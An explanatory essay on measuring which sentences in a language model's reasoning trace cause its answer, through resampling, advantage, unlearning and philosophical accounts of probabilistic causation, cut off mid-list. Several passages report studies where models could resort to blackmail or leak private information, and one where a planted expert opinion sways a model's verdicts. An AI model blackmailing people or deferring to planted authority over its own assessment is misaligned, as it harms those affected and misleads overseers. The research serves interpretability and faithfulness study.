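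*Thought Anchors* uses the sentence as its unit instead of the token. Bogdan and Macar chose it because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and because a sentence often makes a single claim. Their team ran DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from a standard set of competition maths problems. They chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a sentence can change little when the result is nearly certain. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the team drew 100 rollouts at each sentence, ignoring any sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

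Another language model sorted the sentences into eight categories by their role in the reasoning. Calculations were the largest group, at 33%, followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (15.5%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), which include backtracking.

The ranking of categories depended on the measure. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, which makes sense because a model that has to answer immediately can use only what it has already worked out. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, and statements of the final answer had the lowest. Once the model has settled on a plan, it will probably do the calculations in some form even if the next sentence changes, so the plan makes more difference to the answer. The team found a similar pattern when it repeated the experiment on the same questions with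 a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

In one trace, forcing an answer misses a turning point. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first concludes that the answer is 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal and working from there. The share of rollouts with the correct answer then rises sharply. Forced answers show no such rise because the model has not converted anything yet.

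Bogdan and colleagues also checked their results against the network's *attention*, the mechanism that weights some earlier tokens more heavily than others. Some attention units concentrate on a handful of sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. The team compared the attention each sentence received from these units with its effect on later sentences, which they measured by resampling as the change in the probability that a given later sentence, or a paraphrase of it, appears. The rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a second check, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The correlation with the resampling results was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

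The team considers these correlations substantial, given that the resampling estimates are noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention is meant to isolate one sentence's direct effect on another, while resampling also picks up effects that pass through the text between them. This reasoning is reasonable, but correlations this low can't confirm any particular sentence's score. They also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

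The finding about plans may not extend far beyond maths. Macar and colleagues measured counterfactual importance, with 100 rollouts per sentence, in four models given a fictional scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. All the categories of sentence scored about the same. Du and colleagues gave maths problems to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured the change in the probability of the final answer instead. When the model's reasoning mode was on and its solution was correct, expressions of uncertainty were again among the sentences most likely to matter, but so were calculations.

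Even within a category, sentences vary greatly in their effect. In one geometry solution from Du and colleagues, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first time, it refers to the problem setup in general, and the probability of its eventual answer does not change. Later it refers to the coordinates of one particular point, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%.

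### The random draw as a randomiser

Restarting from the same prefix each time removes the confounding that would affect a comparison of past traces. Given the prefix, only the sampler's random numbers determine the next sentence, and they are independent of the random numbers used for the rest of the text. Any correlation between that sentence and the final answer must therefore come from the sentence's effect on the answer.

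The draw therefore has the same role as the coin toss in a randomized trial. Out of every 100 rollouts from the end of step 1, about 20 get the remark about the receipt and about 80 get some other sentence. The two groups share the same history up to the draw, so if their rejection rates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the choice of sentence caused the difference. The groups don't have to be the same size, though unequal sizes make the estimate less precise.

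A researcher can paste step 2 into the prefix instead of waiting for the model to write it by chance. This gives the same probabilities and makes rare sentences practical to test. The count must exclude the original run, because the researcher picked it for ending in rejection and including it would bias the second batch towards rejection.

The same design works for agents. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a method that saves the state of an agent's tools just before an action and restores it for two runs. One run repeats the original action and the other takes an independently drawn alternative. The runs differ only in the action, so the average difference in outcome over many such pairs is the action's effect.

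Sorting the replacements by meaning does not undo the randomisation, because the sorting depends only on the sampled sentence. Sorting rollouts by what the model writes later would be riskier, because the step being tested partly determines that text.

Replacements sampled from the model at a given point are *on-policy*, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them there. Handwritten replacements usually are not, and this can change the measured effect considerably. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or expose private information, and inserted sentences that, for instance, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces mostly had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some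 cases eliminating the behaviour. The handwritten sentences and those from other traces often fitted the context badly, and the model tended to ignore them or quickly write something that overrode them.

### What the draw leaves mixed together

Each draw replaces the whole sentence, so content, wording, tone and length all change at once. In the expense trace, the model might replace "the receipt is missing" with "the amount is within the limit" or "the trip was clearly for work". Both alternatives change the subject, but they are also more favourable. The difference of 0.10 may be an effect of the missing receipt, or any critical remark at that point might have had the same effect. The test cannot separate these explanations, just as a trial of a pill that contains two drugs can show that the pill works but not which drug is responsible.

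To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare step 2 with replacements that criticise the claim on other grounds, or with milder ways of mentioning the receipt. Each comparison uses only some of the rollouts, so the researcher would need many more in total. The model may also hardly ever write certain combinations, such as a cheerful remark about a missing receipt. Small differences in wording can also change the answer. In one maths problem from the 2024 study of single tokens, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after the words "weekly consumption", and $504 if it continued with "by".

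The rate without the step is an average over the other steps the model might write, weighted by how often it writes each one. A rate of 0.50 could mean that every replacement leads to rejection half the time, or that half of them lead to rejection 80% of the time and the other half 20%. In the second case, the remark about the receipt makes rejection more likely than some of its alternatives would and less likely than others.

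The average also depends on which replacements count as different. Suppose that the exact wording of step 2 makes up 5 of the 20 percentage points for sentences with its meaning, and that all 20 lead to rejection 60% of the time. Suppose also that another 30% of replacements make a vaguer complaint about the paperwork, with the same 60% rejection rate. The overall rate before step 2 is still 0.52, but the measured effect can take three values:

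| What counts as "without step 2" | Chance of "reject" without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any other wording | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Any other meaning | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| No complaint about the paperwork at all | 0.44 | 0.16 |

All three differences are correct, but they measure different effects. If the employee's complaint is that the model should not have worried about paperwork, the last difference is probably closest to what they want to know.

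A similarity score makes this choice less visible. The threshold of 0.8 in *Thought Anchors* is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in that dataset, so about half of all replacements would count as different even if most were paraphrases. Some replacements are borderline. In the base-16 problem, one sampled alternative to sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is essentially the same plan and also led to the correct answer. Macar and colleagues also used the median, but with a different embedding model, so the two studies may differ in which replacements they count as different. Recomputing the difference at several thresholds takes no new rollouts and would show how much a result depends on the threshold.

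## Steps that are required but change no probabilities

A researcher can compare the chance of an output just before and just after a step without deciding which replacement sentences count as different. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where systems learn from rewards, this change in chance is called the step's *advantage*. It is easy to estimate and has some convenient mathematical properties, but it can be zero even if the output could not have occurred without the step.

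### Value and advantage

Pick an outcome, such as the output "reject". The *value* of a prefix s, written V(s), is the probability that a rollout from s ends in that outcome. If the model then writes step a, the new prefix is s + a, and the advantage of the step is

A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s)

The outcome can be the correct answer or whatever answer the original run gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the second, which also applies to runs that gave a wrong answer.

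Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, argue that an advantage is a causal effect. With two options, we can measure the effect of one against the other, but with many it is unclear which to use for comparison. So they compare each action with what would normally have happened, defined as the average over everything the system might do at that point.

For the expense claim, the advantages are:

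| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, restating the claim | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Step 2, the missing receipt | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Step 3, "so I should reject it" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| The output "reject" | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.48 |

The total had to be 0.48. The value after one step is also the value before the next, so when we add up the advantages, everything cancels except the first value and the last:

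[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [1 − V(sₙ₋₁)] = 1 − V(s₀)

Here s₀ is the prompt, and the last value is 1 because the outcome has occurred. For every trace that starts from this prompt and ends in rejection, the advantages add up to 0.48, however long the trace is.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives this result for any system where an action fully determines the next state. This includes writing text, because adding a given sentence to a given prefix can produce only one new prefix, but it excludes an agent that waits for a search result or a colleague's reply. For such cases, the paper adds separate terms for the randomness of the environment, and calls the agent's contribution skill and the environment's luck. In a fair lottery, a player's choice of numbers has an advantage of zero, and the draw accounts for the entire win.

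The advantages add up to 0.48, which is how much the probability of rejection rose after the model started writing. Step 3 contributed 0.38 of that rise, but this doesn't make it responsible for 0.38 out of 0.48 of the rejection, because the prompt alone had already made the probability 0.52 and no step gets credit for that. If the prompt had made rejection certain, the advantages would have added up to zero.

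Advantages also average out to zero over the steps that the model might write next. If P(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s, then

Σₐ P(a | s) × [V(s + a) − V(s)] = V(s) − V(s) = 0

because the value before a step is already the average of the values after it. At the point where the model wrote step 2, it had a 20% chance of writing a remark with an advantage of 0.08 and an 80% chance of writing something else, with an average advantage of −0.02. The weighted sum is 0.016 − 0.016 = 0.

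This average covers all runs, including those that end in approval. If a researcher keeps only the runs with a particular output, the average is usually positive. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that among traces that reach the correct answer, the average value never falls from one token to the next. In the expense example, the remark about the receipt appears in 20% of all runs but about 23% of those that end in rejection. The average advantage at that point among rejected claims is therefore about 0.003, slightly above zero. Someone who looked only at rejections would find that the model's reasoning tends to push towards rejection, but selecting for any other outcome would produce the same pattern.

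The probability of a correct answer can still fall as well as rise during a single trace. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on hard competition maths problems and classed only 15–45% of the correct traces as showing a steady rise.

### When the model was certain to write the step

If the model is certain to write a step, that step is the only term in the average, so its advantage is zero. More generally, the earlier formula for comparing conditional probabilities implies that a step the model writes with probability p has an advantage of at most 1 − p. If the model writes a step 99% of the time, the step's advantage is at most 0.01, even if the output would be impossible without it.

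Pan and colleagues describe a simple environment in which the credit goes to an earlier choice instead of the required step. An agent first chooses up or down and receives no reward. It then has only one action available, which brings a reward of 1 if it went up and 0 if it went down. This second action has an advantage of zero in both cases, even though the reward arrives at that step. If the agent chooses up half the time, going up has an advantage of 0.5.

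Advantage therefore shows where in a run the probability of the outcome changed. In the expense trace, that was mostly at step 3. Step 1 has an advantage of zero, for at least two possible reasons. Restating the claim may make no difference to the decision, or the model may restate the claim every time and would misread the amounts if it didn't. The table would look the same in both cases because every rollout from the prompt would include the restatement, so drawing more rollouts would not tell them apart.

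Bachmann and colleagues point out that in mathematics, too, the value may stay flat during a long multiplication that the model needs to do but can do reliably. The value rises when the model completes work that it often gets wrong, which may not be the work a person would find hard. One of their problems asks how long a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The value barely rose when the model set up two equations and solved them for her speed. It rose much more when the model took the seemingly easier step of substituting the speed to find the remaining time.

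Du and colleagues illustrate this with Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values using words like "and" and "not". To evaluate "not (true and false)", a good model first finds that "true and false" is false, then that the whole expression is true. The first step is logically necessary, since the model might have given the wrong answer if it had written something else. But if the model reaches the correct answer from every prefix, the value, or probability of a correct answer, is 1 both before and after the step, so the step's advantage is zero.

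They argue that zero is the right score, even when the reasoning needs the step, because the step adds nothing to what we could already predict about the answer. They also say that advantage is most informative for problems at the edge of a model's abilities, where its answers vary.

This defence is good if we want to know when an answer became likely, but less convincing if we want to know what the answer depended on. A surgeon who washes her hands before every operation would get no credit for it under this measure, although her patients' recoveries depend on it. Similarly, the employee whose claim was rejected may object most to something the model does every time.

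### How often a single step matters

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six maths benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to competition questions. With reasoning mode off, they collected ten responses per problem from three sizes of the open model Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The smallest model also answered problems from three of the benchmarks with reasoning mode on. They split each response into steps at blank lines.

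They then looked for jumps in the value, using the method of levels and jumps described earlier. They called a step *consequential* if the value changed there by more than 0.1, with at least 95% probability, and if the data tied the jump to that step alone. Of 17,310 candidate jumps, 7,563 met these conditions, with a median size of about 0.31. To check the labels, they split the rollouts at each step in half. Of the jumps they found in one half, 97–99% also appeared in the other, compared with only 10–36% of the steps they picked out with separate significance tests.

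Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8% of steps in one group of responses from the smallest model with reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. One was the second remark about a possible mistake in the geometry solution mentioned earlier. That remark uncovered a sign error in a point's position.

Responses to easy problems were less likely to contain a consequential step, as we would expect from the summation result. If a model gives the same answer 98% of the time, the advantages in a run with that answer add up to only 0.02. A step can then have a large positive advantage only if another step has a large negative one.

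The team also sorted responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed over the trace. In some responses it was high throughout, or confidently above 50% at every step. In others it climbed gradually or suddenly, dipped and recovered, rose and then fell, or was never high. With reasoning mode on, the share of responses where it was high throughout rose from 24% to 61%. Among the models without reasoning mode, that share was 25% for the smallest and 39% for the largest.

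Du and colleagues infer that larger models and reasoning modes do better mainly because they have effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins. This doesn't follow, because a high value at the first step shows only that the model will probably reach the correct answer. It may still need 300 steps to get there, and their own Boolean example is a smaller case of the same thing. A better test would make the model answer immediately, as in forced-answer importance, to see whether it already has the answer.

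Wrong answers developed differently. Few were likely from the start (1–3% without reasoning mode and 12% with it). With reasoning mode on, 59% became likely gradually and 24% suddenly. Without it, sudden increases were somewhat more common than gradual ones.

### Adding an expert's opinion to the prompt

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with reasoning mode on, 100 posts whose writers asked whether they had been in the wrong. They chose posts where the online community strongly agreed that the writer had been. The model judged each post twice, once with the plain prompt and once with an added sentence reporting that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong.

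When the prompt included a sentence giving the expert's opinion, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share giving the expert's answer rose from 37% to 95%. The number of consequential steps fell even for the 37 posts where the model had agreed with the expert all along, so the drop was not limited to cases where the answer changed. In the five cases where the model still disagreed with the expert, there was no clear difference between the two prompts, but five cases are too few to say much.

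Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is honest by adding a hint like this and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The paper presents advantage as a complement to this test, since it can show that no step made a difference, including any step that mentions the hint. But most of the result follows from how often the model agreed with the expert. With 95% agreement, the average chance of that answer was already about 0.95 before the model began to reason, so all the steps together could add only about 0.05 on average. The experiment is good evidence that the added sentence largely settled the answer in advance, but it can't show that the reasoning played no part in producing the answer, for the same reason as in the Boolean case.

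### Judging importance from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can tell which steps in a reasoning trace mattered. They gave four models of up to 32 billion parameters the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage.

To score the judges, the team ranked the steps by each judge's estimate of their importance and measured what fraction of the top-ranked steps were consequential, averaged over shorter and longer lists (the area under the precision–recall curve). A random ranking scores about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The team estimated the highest achievable score, or *noise ceiling*, at about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels from the other half. The best judge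 scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On a benchmark that the team had set aside, it scored about a sixth of the ceiling.

Training helped mainly on incorrect responses. After training on examples with known advantages, the same models scored 0.28–0.30 on incorrect responses and 0.065–0.10 on correct ones. Part of the gap may be because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

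The low scores are less surprising given that advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and the trace doesn't include those alternatives. A judge who marked the first step of the Boolean calculation as important would be wrong by this standard, though right that the answer logically requires it. So the experiment shows that the trace is a poor guide to which steps changed the probability of the answer, but it doesn't show whether the trace is also a poor guide to which steps the answer needed.

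### Comparison with KL divergence

Unlike KL divergence, advantage can be positive or negative, and it ignores changes among answers we aren't asking about. Suppose a maths model gives the correct answer half the time both before and after a step, but the step changes the chances of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, about 20 times the score of the remark about the receipt, while the advantage for the correct answer is zero.

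This can also be a drawback. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a trace where the answer 12 is the most likely at first but later loses probability to 18. The advantages for 18 would show that it became more likely, but not that the probability came from 12. To see this, a researcher would have to calculate advantages for each answer separately, which takes no extra rollouts.

Du and colleagues also prefer advantage because counterfactual importance is noisy when the model nearly always writes the same step. If it writes that step 98% of the time, 50 rollouts will contain only one alternative on average. Getting the 385 usable rollouts from the earlier calculation would take about 19,000 draws. Advantage uses all the rollouts, so it doesn't have this problem.

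But for such a step, the advantage can't be larger than 0.02, whatever the step does. The estimate is more stable because the question is easier. Dividing the advantage by 1 − p, as in the earlier formula, gives the difference between writing the step and writing anything else. But when p is 0.98, dividing by 0.02 also makes the sampling error 50 times larger. When p is 1, the model has no alternative to the step, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and no other measure based on the model's own alternatives can score the step either.

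### Changing the weights instead of the text

A researcher could delete the step and force the model to continue without it. But such a prefix is off-policy, and the model may simply repair it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model itself instead. They note that scores based on progress towards the answer may undervalue preparatory steps, whose benefits appear only later. Their method has three stages:

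1. Cut the trace just before the step, make the model answer immediately, and record that answer.
2. Retrain a copy of the model briefly so that it becomes less likely to write the step after that prefix, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to the original. This is a form of *unlearning*.
3. Compare how much probability the original and the retrained copy give to the recorded answer, using the average logarithm per token. The absolute difference is the *interventional step credit*.

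A step that the model always writes can still get a high score, because the method doesn't require any chance of a different output. The method assumes that the model forms an internal prediction of the next step before writing it, and that unlearning the sentence suppresses the computation behind it.

Li and colleagues report encouraging results. When they removed the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces, the model kept more of its accuracy than when they chose steps by attention or by the model's uncertainty. In another test, the retrained copies continued to a final answer, which changed much more often if the copy had unlearned a high-scoring step than a low-scoring one. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar for both groups, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues also used the scores to train a model to reason more briefly.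 Its responses on six maths benchmarks became 62% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%.

These tests suggest that the method is good at finding steps a model can do without. They are weaker evidence that it finds the steps an answer needed, and none of them compares it with advantage. The score also depends on an answer the model gives before writing the step. If the step is a long multiplication, that early answer may be little more than a guess, and a change in the model's confidence in a guess reveals little about the answer it eventually reached. The score has no sign either. Its meaning also depends on how effective and selective the unlearning is, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining a model not to write one multiplication might make it worse at multiplication in general, which a test on unrelated problems could miss.

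A researcher could learn more about step 1 of the expense trace from full rollouts of a retrained model than from the step's score. They could train the model to restate the claim less often, draw several hundred rollouts from the prompt, and see whether the rejection rate moved away from 0.52. If it did, the decision probably relied on the restatement, even though the restatement's advantage was zero. If it didn't, the researcher would still have to check that the model hadn't restated the claim in other words. The retrained model also differs from the one that rejected the claim, so the result would be evidence about the original only if the retraining had changed little else.

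## Causes that lower the probability, and bystanders that raise it

The tests so far compare how likely an output is with and without a step. They would identify causes correctly if every cause made its effect more likely and nothing else did. Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* examines both parts of this condition for actual causes. He thinks the probability-raising theory of causation can handle causes that seem to lower the probability of their effects, but that events which raise the probability of an effect without causing it are a real threat to the theory.

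### Causes that make their effects less likely

A golfer slices her shot well to the right of the hole. The ball hits a tree, bounces back and drops in for a hole-in-one. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely, yet it seems to have caused this one. The example is Deborah Rosen's, and Suppes discussed it in 1970.

A reasoning trace can follow the same sort of path. In another invented example, a model is solving a maths problem. Most openings lead to a standard method, and the model then gets the right answer 70% of the time. In one run it opens with a formula that doesn't apply, and the chance of a right answer falls to 40%. But the formula leads to a contradiction, which leads the model to notice a symmetry in the problem, and the chance rises to 95%. The model gets the answer right. The false start scores −0.30, so anyone looking for steps with positive scores would miss it, even though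 it led to the right answer in this run.

Hitchcock replies that causal claims are *contrastive*, meaning that they are true or false relative to a particular alternative. Instead of slicing the ball, the golfer could have hit it squarely, missed it or not swung at all. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than not swinging would have, and so caused it relative to that alternative, but it made one less likely than a square hit would have, which is why we say that the ball went in despite the slice. Hitchcock holds that neither alternative is objectively correct. He shows that ordinary speech works this way with an example from Fred Dretske, in which the police arrest Susan after she steals a bicycle. Her *stealing* the bicycle, rather than buying it, caused the arrest, but her stealing the *bicycle*, rather than something else, did not if the police would have arrested her for stealing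 anything else.

When a researcher resamples a step, the model chooses the alternatives. Most replacements for the false start would be sensible openings, so the score of −0.30 mostly compares the false start with those, which is like comparing the slice with a square hit. To get the equivalent of comparing the slice with not swinging, the researcher would have to impose something the model rarely does, such as guessing without any working. The contrastive view explains what a negative score means, but it doesn't settle which comparison we should care about.

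Another way to handle the false start is to look at what came between it and the answer. On Lewis's account, a cause only has to raise the chance of the next event in a chain. Suppose the model notices the symmetry in 25% of rollouts after the false start and in 1% after other openings. After the false start, the chance of a right answer is 95% if the model notices the symmetry and about 22% if it doesn't. Each event in the chain therefore raises the chance of the next, although the false start lowers the chance of a right answer overall. Researchers can measure this with existing rollouts if they check each one for the symmetry as well as the answer.

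### Bystanders

In an example of Hitchcock's, two gunmen fire at a Ming vase. Each has a 50% chance of hitting it, independently of the other, so the vase has a 75% chance of shattering. The first gunman hits the vase and shatters it, and the second misses. The second shot raised the chance of shattering from 50% to 75%, but it didn't cause the vase to shatter.

Suppose the expense model is now judging a different claim, for a hotel and a dinner. It always checks whether the hotel was too expensive, and the hotel fails this check half the time. In this run the model also writes, "I should check whether the dinner was for business." The dinner fails that check half the time too, independently of the hotel result. The model rejects the claim if either check fails, so adding the dinner check raises the chance of rejection from 0.50 to 0.75. In this run, the dinner passes but the hotel fails,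 so the model rejects the claim.

The dinner step had no part in this rejection. But a researcher who resamples from just before it will find a rejection rate of 0.75 with the step and 0.50 without it, however many rollouts they draw. They would find the same two rates if the hotel had been accepted and the dinner refused, in which case the dinner step would have been a cause. The two runs are identical up to the end of the dinner step, so no formula that uses only these rates can distinguish them. A third of the rejections that follow the dinner step are, like this one, due to the hotel alone.

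Some philosophers deny that there is always a fact about which of two possible causes produced an effect. James Woodward describes a mouse that develops a stomach tumour after exposure to two carcinogens, each of which raises the chance of a tumour. He asks why it couldn't be that only one of them caused it. The example comes from a 1989 book by Paul Humphreys, who holds that both chemicals contribute to the chance of a tumour, and that nothing else causal happens after that. Lewis takes the same view. Hitchcock calls this the *probability pool*, and illustrates it with two men who pool their dollars to buy two lottery tickets in both their names. One ticket wins, but there is no fact about whose dollar bought it. There would be such a fact if each man had bought his own ticket and they had agreed to share any winnings.

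Some cases seem to work like the pool. Suppose a rope has a 50% chance of breaking if either of two people pulls it and a 75% chance if both do. Both pull and it breaks. It would be odd to insist that one pull broke it and the other did nothing. The vase is different because each bullet has its own path, and only one path ends at the vase. The probabilities can't explain this difference, since they are the same in both cases.

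Traces can be of either kind. The run with the hotel and the dinner is like the vase, because the text records a separate result for each check. But a model might list two complaints and then draw "reject" from a distribution that both have shifted. This is more like the rope, because no part of that single draw belongs to one complaint or the other. On the view of Humphreys and Lewis, both complaints are then causes and there is nothing further to discover.

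The disagreement has practical consequences. Hitchcock gives the example of a pregnant woman exposed to a chemical that raises the chance of a birth defect, which also sometimes occurs without exposure. If the child has the defect, American courts ask the further question of whether the chemical caused it. If the probabilities are objective and the pool picture is right, there may be no further question to answer.

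When one route did produce the effect, the evidence for it need not lie between the cause and the effect. Hitchcock imagines two carbon-14 atoms in a box beside a detector. The detector registers a decay, and one of the atoms is now nitrogen. It seems that this atom set off the detector and the other did not, although each had made a detection more likely. Hitchcock is cautious about the example because it depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. He notes that Jonathan Schaffer has a similarly structured example. Schaffer calls such cases *overlappings* because two processes that could each produce the effect are under way at the same time.

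### Restarting from later points

If resampling from before the dinner step can't show that it was idle, a later restart might. That depends on which check the model finishes first. The table gives the chance of rejection at each point in the run:

| Point in the run | Dinner checked first | Hotel checked first |
|---|---|---|
| With another step in place of the dinner step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the dinner step | 0.75 | 0.75 |
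| After the first result | 0.50 (dinner accepted) | 1 (hotel too expensive) |
| After the second result | 1 | 1 |

If the model checks the dinner first, the chance of rejection falls back to 0.50 when it accepts the dinner, which cancels the dinner step's contribution of 0.25. The hotel result then accounts for the whole rise to 1. If the model checks the hotel first, the chance goes straight to 1 and stays there. Nothing later cancels the 0.25, so the dinner step appears to have contributed to the rejection.

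Hitchcock reports Ned Hall's suggestion that we compare chances shortly before the effect instead of at the time of the cause, which would help with both orders. By then the second gunman's bullet is on a path that will miss, and the vase is just as likely to shatter as if he had never fired. A related option is to hold the first bullet's path fixed, so that it is certain to hit and the second shot makes no difference to the chance of shattering.

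For the expense claim, this means removing the dinner step while keeping the finding that the hotel was too expensive. The chance of rejection is 1 with or without the dinner step, so the test correctly finds that the step has no effect. Ordinary rollouts can't be used here, because they would repeat the hotel check, which would favor the employee half the time. The researcher has to cut the dinner passages from the trace, keep the hotel passage and restart from the end of the edited text. But the hotel passage may refer to the dinner, and even if it doesn't, the model may have been very unlikely to write the edited text itself.

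Hitchcock himself doubts these remedies because they rely on probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the second bullet could still swerve into the vase until the last moment, the second shot still raises the chance of shattering. He adds that we don't need to know such details to be sure that the second gunman didn't break the vase. Language models have this problem because the softmax gives every token some probability and the model can reopen a question it has settled. If there is a 5% chance that it returns to the dinner and refuses it, the chance of rejection after "the dinner is fine" is 0.525 instead of 0.50. The dinner step still makes a small difference, and a researcher who wants to ignore that difference has to choose a threshold.

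### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The but-for test can fail even when no chance is involved. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. This is *preemption*, in which one process causes the effect and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have caused it. Similarly, in a trace at temperature zero, the model might reject a claim because of a missing receipt, but if a researcher removes the remark about the receipt, the model might find another fault and reject the claim anyway.

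The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two versions that involve chance. In one, Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but has a 10% chance of departing from his plan. He hits 90% of the time and she hits half the time. In the other, both throw at once, and Suzy hits but Billy misses.

| Event | Chance of shattering with it | Chance without it | Was it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when neither ever misses | 1 | 1 | Yes |
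| Suzy's throw, when Billy is a better backup | 0.545 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Billy's throw, when both throw and he misses | 0.95 | 0.50 | No |

Schaffer calls Billy's throw in the last row a *fizzler*, and the dinner step is one too. Lewis's chains can deal with the middle row because, once Billy has failed to throw, Suzy's rock in mid-air is the only threat to the bottle, and it would not be there without her throw. But according to the encyclopedia, even Lewis accepted that his theory has trouble with other kinds of preemption and with events that raise a probability without being causes. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, but none fits every intuition about such cases.

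### Describing the outcome more precisely

Barney smokes and spends a lot of time in the sun, and he develops skin cancer. Smoking raised his chance of getting some kind of cancer, but it didn't cause the cancer he got. The natural reply is that "cancer" is too vague a description of what happened, because smoking didn't raise his chance of skin cancer. Hitchcock generalizes this into the principle that even if C raises the probability of E, we should not say that C caused E if there are more precise descriptions of the two events under which C doesn't raise the probability of E.

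This principle is easy to apply to the expense claim if the output includes the reasons for the decision. A researcher only has to sort the rollouts by the reason given as well as by the decision. The chance of a rejection that mentions the hotel is 0.50 with or without the dinner step, so by this principle the dinner step is not a cause. If the output is only the word "reject", the rollouts can't be sorted by reason.

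Hitchcock finds the principle less natural for the vase. We could describe precisely how it broke, but nobody needs that to know whose bullet broke it. The second shot might also have slightly raised the chance of that exact pattern of fragments. Text poses a worse problem, because a rejection has thousands of precise descriptions, and some will be less likely after a step that caused it. If the letter opens with "Unfortunately", and the remark about the receipt makes that opening rarer, the principle would rule out the remark as a cause because of a stylistic detail. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which details count.

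The principle also only removes causes. It does nothing for the golfer's slice or for Suzy's throw.

### Following the route to the outcome

Looking for a physical connection probably doesn't let us avoid probabilities and counterfactuals. Wesley Salmon's theory of causation centers on continuous processes, such as the bullet's path from the first gun to the vase. No bullet reached the vase from the second gun, but light and sound travelled to it from the second gunman, and Hitchcock points out that the theory gives us no way to explain why they are the wrong sort of process. If we require enough energy to shatter a vase, we have to say how much is enough, and our answer will probably refer to probabilities or counterfactuals again.

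Causes are also not always connected to their effects by a process. A secret service agent who jumps in front of a bullet causes the intended victim to survive, but no relevant process runs from the agent to the victim.

In *Causes as Probability-Raisers of Processes* (2001), Schaffer combines processes with probabilities. He proposes that a cause must raise the probability of the process that led to the effect, but not necessarily of the effect itself. This gives the right answer in every case so far. The slice made the route via the tree more likely. Suzy's throw made the flight of her rock more likely, whatever Billy would have done. The false start made the model more likely to notice the symmetry. But the second gunman did not raise the probability of the first bullet's flight, nor did the dinner step raise the probability of finding that the hotel was too expensive.

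To apply the idea, a researcher would first identify the passages that led to the output, then resample from before the candidate step and count how often passages with the same meaning appear. The hotel finding appears in half of the rollouts whether or not they include the dinner step. This method needs no unnatural edits and uses rollouts that a standard test already produces.

The account is weakest at its first stage, where it assumes we know which process produced the effect. Hitchcock's question about light and sound arises again there. In a trace, the natural candidate is the reasoning the model wrote, but a written finding may not be what changed the probabilities. The researcher should at least check by resampling the finding itself. If the model is just as likely to reject the claim when it doesn't find the hotel too expensive, the process must run through something else.

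### Holding the other route fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and to ask what would happen if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, explains their definition of an actual cause with a story about two crime bosses. Corleone orders Sonny to kill a police chief, and Barzini orders Turk to do the same. Sonny gets there first and kills the chief, so Turk never shoots. The main equations are:

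- Sonny shoots if Corleone gives the order.
- Turk shoots if Barzini gives the order and Sonny doesn't shoot.
- The chief dies if Sonny or Turk shoots.

If Corleone had given no order, Turk would have killed the chief, so the death doesn't depend on Corleone's order. Halpern and Pearl's definition has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both occurred.
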